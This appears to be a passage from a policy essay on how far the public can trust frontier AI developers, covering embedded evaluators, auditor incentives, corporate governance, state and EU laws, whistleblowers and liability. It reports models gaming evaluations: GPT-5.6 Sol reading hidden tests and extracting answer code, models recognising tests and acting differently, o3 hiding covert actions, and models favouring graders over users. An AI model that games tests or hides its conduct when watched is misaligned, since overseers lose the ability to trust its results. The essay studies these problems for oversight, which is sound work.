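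### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it did so because it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant, since some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares the METR team to examiners who work inside large banks.

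METR's first large product of this closer access was its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The assessment was close to an AAL-2 audit in length and access, but it examined how fast Anthropic was progressing rather than all of its safety work.

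METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measurement gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it listed important evidence that it could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

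OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and delaying publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them and whether anyone would notice. Transluce has the narrower task of reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests in a six-week pilot, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

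These terms fall short of the "employee level" access for outside researchers that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September, and many safety researchers told NPR that the programme was much more restrictive (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. He also thinks OpenAI is probably retreating from Altman's pledge, because it now presents the programme as fulfilling its weaker commitment under the White House accord.

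By early December OpenAI and Apollo disagreed about the terms of their agreement. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites researchers who think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the agreement. But Apollo had insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and the public learned of the dispute within three weeks of the announcement. Without such a right, readers might have seen only a reassuring report in the spring and assumed that it covered everything in the original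 plan.

The developer chose the assessor in all the arrangements below, which differ more in who controls publication and who pays.

| Arrangement | Who may redact, delay or block | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the text, and could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information | METR took no money from OpenAI |
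| METR inside Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Anthropic cannot veto findings; it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides what belongs in them | METR takes no money from Anthropic, but gets free use of its models |
| Four assessors inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | The assessors publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays | METR takes no money; Transluce had done no paid evaluations when it last updated its policy |
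| Accenture at Anthropic, from September 2026 | Accenture has less access than METR and more limited rights to publish | Anthropic |

The terms of outside review have improved quickly. Anthropic could veto a METR review in March but had given up that power by October. Its written policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, still requires less than Anthropic now does. The policy calls for outside review of only some risk reports, so Anthropic could dismiss METR's team without breaking it, though that would break a public pledge its chief executive made in September.

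METR reports that testers working inside Anthropic and OpenAI discovered new weaknesses in the systems each company uses to monitor its own AI agents. But developers have a legitimate reason to be careful about whom they let in, because an assessor can leak secrets or have them stolen. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in August. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

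### Three answers from one test

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a model can be hard to measure even when the developer cooperates. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a version without safeguards, and the raw chain of thought. METR wanted to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

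The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one case it used early submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts.

| How METR counted detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
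|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Each of the three ways to score attempts that involve cheating has a fault. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for estimating a long time horizon. The highest of the three estimates is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR did not regard any of them as a robust measurement.

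METR concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion was probably right, but an evaluation meant to provide independent evidence depended partly on the developer's own results.

METR also told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the text only for confidential material, and says the review changed none of its conclusions. OpenAI seems to have behaved well, but the contract did not require it to, so a reader of a favourable conclusion has to rely on METR's account of how the company used its power.

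### Models that recognise tests

A test can also mislead when it accurately records how a model behaves in the test but the model behaves differently elsewhere. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues studied whether models could tell tests from real use. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from each. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

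Recognising a test matters only if it changes how a model behaves, and there is evidence that it does for some models. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being tested, and experiments showed that such reasoning made covert actions less likely. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement would disappear outside the tests.

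More recent work suggests one way training could produce this problem. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from Apollo and OpenAI took versions of o3 from successive stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that the grader of its work wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader wanted. A model that mainly wants to please its grader may do very well in a safety test, but that result would give no assurance about what it will do when no grader is present.

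In June, METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. The model also cheated openly. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour, because this suggested that the company would also catch something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the models could have learned to avoid detection.

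Passing a safety test is weak evidence that a model is well behaved if a model that hid its aims would pass almost as often. Suppose a well-behaved model would pass 99 per cent of the time and one that hid its aims would pass 95 per cent of the time. An evaluator who thought the two equally probable before the test should raise her estimate that the model is well behaved only from 50 to 51 per cent after a pass. More tests of the same kind would add little if the second model could recognise them all. She would learn more from evidence that is likely to differ between the two models, such as records of how training changed the model or measurements of its internal activity.

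Car regulators faced a similar problem with Volkswagen. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, although both models had passed the official laboratory test. Software in the cars detected the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully turned on the pollution controls only during the test.

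The road tests exposed the discrepancy but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars to fix them. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators had refused to approve its new diesel models without a proper explanation. By then it had sold about 11 million cars with the software worldwide. Auditors who only compared the tested car with those in the showroom would have found nothing wrong, because the cars were identical. The AAL-2 check that the audited model is the deployed one would likewise miss a model that behaves differently when tested.

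Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise tests, but an AI model might learn to do so without anyone intending it. An honest developer could then publish accurate test results and be as mistaken as its readers about how the model behaves outside tests. The AI equivalent of a road test is observing how models behave in real use. Developers can do this at a large scale, but it comes too late to inform the first release, and it depends on the monitoring systems in which testers have found weaknesses.

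An auditor who tests behaviour can report what a model did in particular conditions, but the public wants to know what it will do in untested ones, which depends on aims and abilities that the tests may not reveal. METR accepts that ordinary tests before release cannot show whether models are simply getting better at evading monitoring, and that finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems. Such access would narrow the gap between what auditors can establish and what the public wants to know, but even full access would not close it, because no one yet knows how to read a model's aims reliably from its internal activity.

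Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety, for a related reason. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She argues that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Financial auditors can apply accounting rules, but AI auditors often have to decide what a claim means before they can check it. This objection is strongest for claims about a model's aims. It applies less to ordinary factual questions, such as whether a company tested a model before release or trained on its chain of thought.

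### Choosing and paying the auditor

An auditor with good methods and full access may still give a false report if she would lose business by being honest. The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, India, where the law required polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system there and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

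Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. When the researchers had independent technicians measure the emissions, 59 per cent of plants were over the limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed how the audits worked:

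- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not look for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They had technicians repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from finding auditors of better character.

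The economists made these changes together, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The repeat measurements may have been essential, because an auditor who expects nobody to check her work has less reason to do it properly, whoever pays her. They are also the hardest part to copy in AI. Two technicians who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two evaluators who tested GPT-5.6 Sol could, in good faith, get results that differ by a factor of twenty because they counted cheating differently. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, also said that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, EconoTimes reports.

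No current AI arrangement assigns auditors at random or pays them from a common fund. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic defends the arrangement on the grounds that no settled system for funding such work exists. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, which might do a lot to train new evaluators. But Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and an alarming report about a leading model could hurt that business. Anthropic planned to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators, including how to fund them.

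The non-profit assessors have avoided the most obvious conflict of interest. METR is funded by donations, but refuses them from employees of frontier developers. It has not accepted funding from the companies either, though it uses a significant amount of their models' output free of charge. In the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million, so it could probably withstand a dispute with any one developer. Transluce is more exposed. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from that of OpenAI employees. The donations had no conditions, but a large fall in Anthropic's value could still hurt Transluce. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, has Anthropic as an investor, so OpenAI has given access to an assessor that its main rival partly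 owns.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR fails as a check even though it doesn't take Anthropic's money, because it has too few staff, Anthropic could revoke any authority it has, and its ties would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them.

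Gyges is right that METR's authority is weak. Anthropic can dismiss METR whenever it wants, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. METR also admitted that when it investigated OpenAI's agents, the fear of discouraging future invitations affected how it wrote its report. His concern about staffing has some merit too, since METR lists only about 25 technical employees and has to divide them between at least two developers and its own research. But he goes too far in concluding that METR provides no meaningful check. Its reviewers have found errors in Anthropic's reports and rejected the reasoning in one of them, which is more than the typical Gujarat auditor did. The social ties are a harder problem, because almost everyone who understands frontier models well enough to audit them has worked with, trained with or befriended people who build them. Random assignment would help less than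 it did in Gujarat, because there are only a handful of qualified auditors.

### Whether verification can mislead

Some critics of auditing think that checks can create unearned trust. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits often produce comfort rather than knowledge, and that organisations respond by becoming easier to audit instead of better at their work. The Nimrod safety case produced this kind of comfort, because an independent adviser's signature made people less likely to look at the aircraft.

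Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can be right about what they examined and still misjudge a company's overall risk. An auditor might approve a company's best-known product while the company runs a more dangerous model internally, as OpenAI did in July 2026. An auditor might also inspect the security of the company's public service when thieves could reach the model's weights by another route.

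Technical methods can make this worse because they look exact. A cryptographic record can prove that nobody changed a log after a machine wrote it, but not that the log covers the right events. Even if a perfect AAL-4 audit established that a company had no secret training runs, the model from its one disclosed run could still be dangerous. The levels are also easy to misunderstand. They measure how well the auditor could examine the company, so a company with an AAL-3 audit is not necessarily safer than one with an AAL-1 audit, and an AAL-3 auditor might reach a very unfavourable conclusion.

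I think this objection is strong against audit reports that leave out their limits, but weak against audits in general. Without an audit, people usually judge a company by its press releases and reputation, which mislead more easily. Brundage and colleagues want every report to list its assumptions and to lapse when one stops being true, for instance because the company has changed its safeguards. They also want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can.

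Cotra proposes publishing more of the evidence, so that outsiders don't have to accept an auditor's private judgement in place of the company's. This would help most where experts disagree about what the evidence means, as METR and Anthropic did about the pace of AI research. But publication can also help other developers go faster, a risk that private audits avoid. Anthropic believed that publishing much of the evidence METR found most informative in November would have had this effect.

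## Rules and structures meant to hold whoever runs the company

An auditor can report that a developer is taking a dangerous risk but usually can't make the developer stop. Structural constraints (laws, ownership arrangements, board powers and technical devices) are meant to limit a company's conduct whoever is in charge. But people still have to use or enforce these constraints, and someone can usually change them. The constraints therefore shift some trust from the company's leaders to other people, and outsiders need to know who those people are and what could stop them from acting.

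### OpenAI's board

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. It set up a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control, and its rules let only a minority of directors hold a stake in the business. In June 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive, told a Bloomberg conference that no one person should be trusted with AI. He said the board could fire him and added, "I think that's important."

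On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and his colleagues. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, signed the employees' letter. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days after the dismissal and that most of the directors who had removed him left.

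The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned their decision, but they could not run the company without its staff. Many employees had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. They may also have thought the board was wrong, since it had hardly explained itself. The episode shows that employees and a major investor can defeat a board decision that they have no formal right to veto. It doesn't show that no board could remove a popular chief executive, because one that could point to a specific hidden danger might have kept more support.

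The reasons for the dismissal are still in dispute. Fortune reports that safety was one of them. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal, instead attributed it to a breakdown in trust, and found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him. OpenAI's new board commissioned the review and published only a summary, so outsiders have to take much of it on OpenAI's word. Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Two of the new directors replied that WilmerHale had rejected the idea that any safety concern required replacing him. Both accounts could be true, because directors who cannot rely on what they are told about safety cannot supervise it, even if they have no particular danger in mind.

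In October 2025, OpenAI's commercial business became a public benefit corporation, a kind of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26 per cent of it and could appoint and remove every director. Delaware's attorney general obtained a stricter rule for safety and security, under which the directors may consider only the mission. In a memorandum with California's attorney general, OpenAI also confirmed that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own thresholds.

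These terms are stronger than the pre-2023 ones in one important respect, because OpenAI has now made promises to public officials who can act if it breaks them. But many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce this conflict of interest. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became a Foundation director in September 2026, has no vote on the commercial one.

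In ordinary cases, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision only after it finds out that something is wrong. Even OpenAI's incident leaders lacked vital information in July 2026, and a committee of outside directors could easily have known less. The power to halt a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in either, because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. To prevent that, the committee would have needed to know that the company's procedures for testing models were inadequate, and to use its broader power over safety procedures.

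### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it decided that this was not enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law permits directors of such a company to consider the public, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. In Delaware, shareholders who sue to enforce the balance between profit and purpose must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Members of the public cannot bring such a suit, even if a model has harmed them.

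Anthropic created a trust whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. Through a special share, the trust elects four of the seven directors. Those directors can dismiss the chief executive, but the prospectus for Anthropic's 2026 share offering denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

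To stop Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model, the trustees would first have to learn of the danger. The lawyers who designed the trust gave them a broad right to request information but let the company withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidential data (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). If advice failed, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had chosen to intervene, or replace them with others who would. Those directors would then have to overrule the chief executive, or dismiss him and keep enough staff to carry on. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring such a release to go to the board.

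Even the trust's board majority has not always existed in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 7 October, noted that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders, and the company's charter let the chief executive break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat.

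#### Choosing the trustees

Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote for one-year terms, renewable without limit. Before appointing anyone, they must notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, explains that stock-exchange rules would normally require such a committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board. The company thus has a chance to influence who oversees it, though the notice requirement does not give the committee a veto.

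Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023, looking for people with "strong character" and knowledge of AI. Frazier calls the selection "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trust was meant to reduce reliance on the character of Anthropic's leaders, but it relies partly on the character of trustees those leaders initially chose.

Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation, remains from that group. The other trustees in October were Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) objects to Fontaine's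 role because of his ties to the security establishment. The trustees' main task is to choose directors, for which a former central banker may be well qualified. But they also have to recognise when those directors are accepting bad technical advice, which an experienced safety researcher would help them do.

#### Changing the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust, it said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow over time, but Anthropic did not say how large it was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post by critics, pointed out that if the majority was easy to assemble, the trust might be unable to resist the people it was meant to restrain. In early October 2026, neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public, and loops urged Anthropic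 to publish both.

Anthropic answered that the trust is an experiment, and companies seldom get such things right the first time. Overseers who cannot be removed can also do harm. After Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. When Ben & Jerry's decided in 2021 to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, American states responded by selling almost $1 billion of pension-fund holdings. Fortune quotes the law professor Jesse Fried, who called the arrangement "ill-considered" because Unilever could not easily remove the board members, whatever damage they did. Anthropic had a good reason to provide some way of overruling its trustees, but no obvious reason to keep the required majority secret.

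Since the share offering in November, it seems that insiders could overrule Anthropic's trustees, rather than the investors critics had worried about. A single new share gives Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, which also lets them choose the three directors that the trust does not. Holders of ordinary shares divide the remaining 49.9 per cent. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the stock, have no general vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Anthropic told buyers of ordinary shares in the prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees, who have their own class of voting shares, agree.

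Anthropic describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in a letter to investors they keep the option of moving more slowly for the sake of safety, even if the company loses its competitive position. Their control makes it much harder for shareholders to punish them for slowing down, and equally hard to punish them for being careless. Each founder owns about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of them, but at the offer price of $83 the remaining fifth would still be worth about $4 billion. The founders' special vote lapses once the group that holds it has included fewer than three of them for 90 days, while the trust's share never expires.

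People and companies without votes can also put pressure on a board. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in 2023, and its influence came from its money and its offer of jobs. Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Zinner points out that suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on some of their financing, though he found no evidence that any supplier had used these rights to press the company. Employees could also leave. An Anthropic board that wanted to dismiss its chief executive would be in a stronger legal position than OpenAI's was, but could face the same practical threat.

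In his 2025 essay *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy*, Mikhail Samin argues more broadly that Anthropic's leaders privately assured people they would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities and later did so, with no strong, independent body to hold them to their assurances. Anthropic's general reply is that it can do effective safety research only if it builds frontier models and succeeds commercially. That is a reason for the policy, but it doesn't answer the complaint about governance. The trust now elects a majority of directors, which partly answers that complaint. But there seems to be no public example of the trustees overruling Anthropic's leaders on safety, so outsiders can't tell whether the trustees rarely need to or are unwilling to.

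### Laws that enforce a company's own standard

A legislature can bind a developer without its founders' consent, but the main laws on frontier AI safety mostly require companies to write, publish and follow their own rules.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act; the European Commission gained power to fine developers on 2 August 2026 |
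| What the developer discloses | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework | A framework and model reports to the regulator; summaries to the public where necessary |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | None required, but the developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators | None required | Outside evaluation of most new models, with exceptions |
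| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more |

SB 53's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law lists subjects that a framework must cover, such as how the company sets thresholds and protects its model weights, but the company chooses the thresholds and what to do when a model crosses them. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval.

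Anthropic's response shows how much room the law leaves companies. Shortly before it took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, separate from the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher calls the legal document significantly thinner and criticizes it for defining tiers of risk without attaching binding protections to them. She writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. Anthropic says it keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice that can go beyond the law's requirements. This is a reasonable way to separate ambitions from legal duties, but it means California can't enforce most of the commitments people cite when they praise Anthropic.

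The law should still make a difference when a company adds exceptions after the fact. According to Gallagher, about a week after xAI set its 50 per cent limit on dishonesty in August 2025, it released a coding model with a 71.9 per cent dishonesty rate on the same test and explained that the limit didn't apply to coding models. If a company did this with its legal framework today, California's attorney general could ask a court whether the framework had always included the exception. A company could avoid this by writing the exception in advance.

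Dean Ball, a policy analyst, defends SB 53's lack of detailed standards. He thinks the technology is changing too fast for legislators to write good ones, and that technologists should lead. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but points out that companies don't write the accounting rules their auditors apply. In the United States, an expert nonprofit writes those rules under the oversight of a federal regulator. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, for governments to set the outcomes they want and license private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Nobody has yet built such a system for frontier AI. Gallagher's argument is stronger, because Ball's point about expertise supports giving the task to experts, but they don't have to work for the company that wants to release the model.

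New York came closer to setting a standard of its own. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version agreed with the governor dropped that ban and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

Fines on this scale alone provide little deterrence. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A prosecutor might count several violations, and a company would also dislike the publicity. The EU's penalties are much more serious. A fine of three per cent of Anthropic's revenue from just the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. The European Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. But a company that signs the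 EU Code still sets its own risk thresholds, and the regulator needs skilled staff and political support to challenge them.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This part of the law applies regardless of what the company chose to promise. Anthropic's share offering has given it a similar duty towards investors, who can sue over false statements in a prospectus. Anthropic disclosed in that prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Such laws give even a dishonest company a reason to be truthful, although investors' lawsuits protect the public only when a danger also matters to the share price.

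SB 53's incident rules leave a larger gap. Companies must report loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report when a model deceives them to escape their controls outside a test, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Companies could plausibly argue that most of the break-ins of 2026 met neither condition.

Legislatures can also repeal their laws or lose the power to make them. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks or independent checks in their place. Developers lobby on such bills, which gives them some influence over how long the laws that constrain them last.

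### People who can report a breach

Regulators can't enforce a framework if they never learn that a company has ignored it. SB 53 therefore protects some employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can tell the attorney general, federal authorities or a person with authority inside the company. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep its directors informed of the reports it receives there.

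The law prohibits contracts that would prevent these reports, which should stop a repeat of the worst effects of OpenAI's old exit agreements. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also contained promises not to criticise the company, and that some had been unclear about whether the people who signed could disclose those promises. It said it would not enforce the promises against anyone raising safety concerns.

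SB 53 protects only whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A product engineer who happened to see a rogue agent's messages would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality. That is a serious limit because much dangerous conduct is legal. Under SB 53, an employee also has to judge whether a danger is catastrophic, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

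SB 53 doesn't list outside safety organisations among the recipients to whom staff can report with protection, so it probably wouldn't have helped the three researchers OpenAI dismissed for allegedly sharing information with one, even if they were reporting a catastrophic danger. Companies can reasonably object to letting staff give secrets to any group they trust. But outside organisations often have the expertise to understand a warning, while a prosecutor's office may need months to work out whether it is serious.

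In August 2026, EU law began protecting people who report breaches of the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office already had an anonymous channel for these reports. A researcher who wins a case over her dismissal may still find that the few other companies doing similar work don't want to hire her. So these laws reduce how much courage a whistleblower needs, but they still depend on someone in the right job being brave enough to report.

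### Liability and its limits

If a developer has to pay for the harm it causes, it has a financial reason to prevent harm, even if it cares nothing for the victims. Courts can apply this pressure without deciding in advance which safeguards a company should use. But victims generally have to show that the company's model caused their loss and, in a negligence case, that the company failed to take reasonable care. They also cannot sue over harm they don't know about, such as an undetected break-in.

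Liability can give a company too little reason to prevent damage that would exceed everything it owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem". Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion and a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. For $2 billion a year it could reduce the chance to 0.1 per cent. This would save the public an average of $9 billion a year (0.9 per cent of $1 trillion), far more than the precaution costs. But the company can't lose more than $100 billion, so its own average saving is only $0.9 billion a year. A company guided by liability alone would not spend the $2 billion.

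Japanese law made Tepco, the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant, liable without limit for damage from the 2011 accident. In 2016 the government estimated the total cost, including clean-up and compensation, at 21.5 trillion yen. Tepco could not have paid this. The state had already rescued the company and taken control of it in 2012, and in practice the public supplied much of the money.

Governments could require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them and charge careless ones more. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and contribute to a common pool after a serious accident, but the pool holds only about $16 billion, and the law limits their liability beyond it. Insurers would also struggle to price a catastrophe that has never happened. To get around this, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a developer causes a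 smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, courts add punitive damages for the catastrophic risk it ran. The company would then pay for its recklessness while it still had money. This suits near misses such as the Hugging Face break-in, but it requires courts to estimate how likely a disaster was, and even METR and Anthropic's own staff disagree about much simpler facts.

Liability is therefore most useful for harms that are common, traceable and small enough for the company to pay for. For the largest harms, outsiders still have to rely on the leaders' wish to avoid a disaster that would also ruin them, and on how accurately the leaders judge its probability.

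### Technical proof

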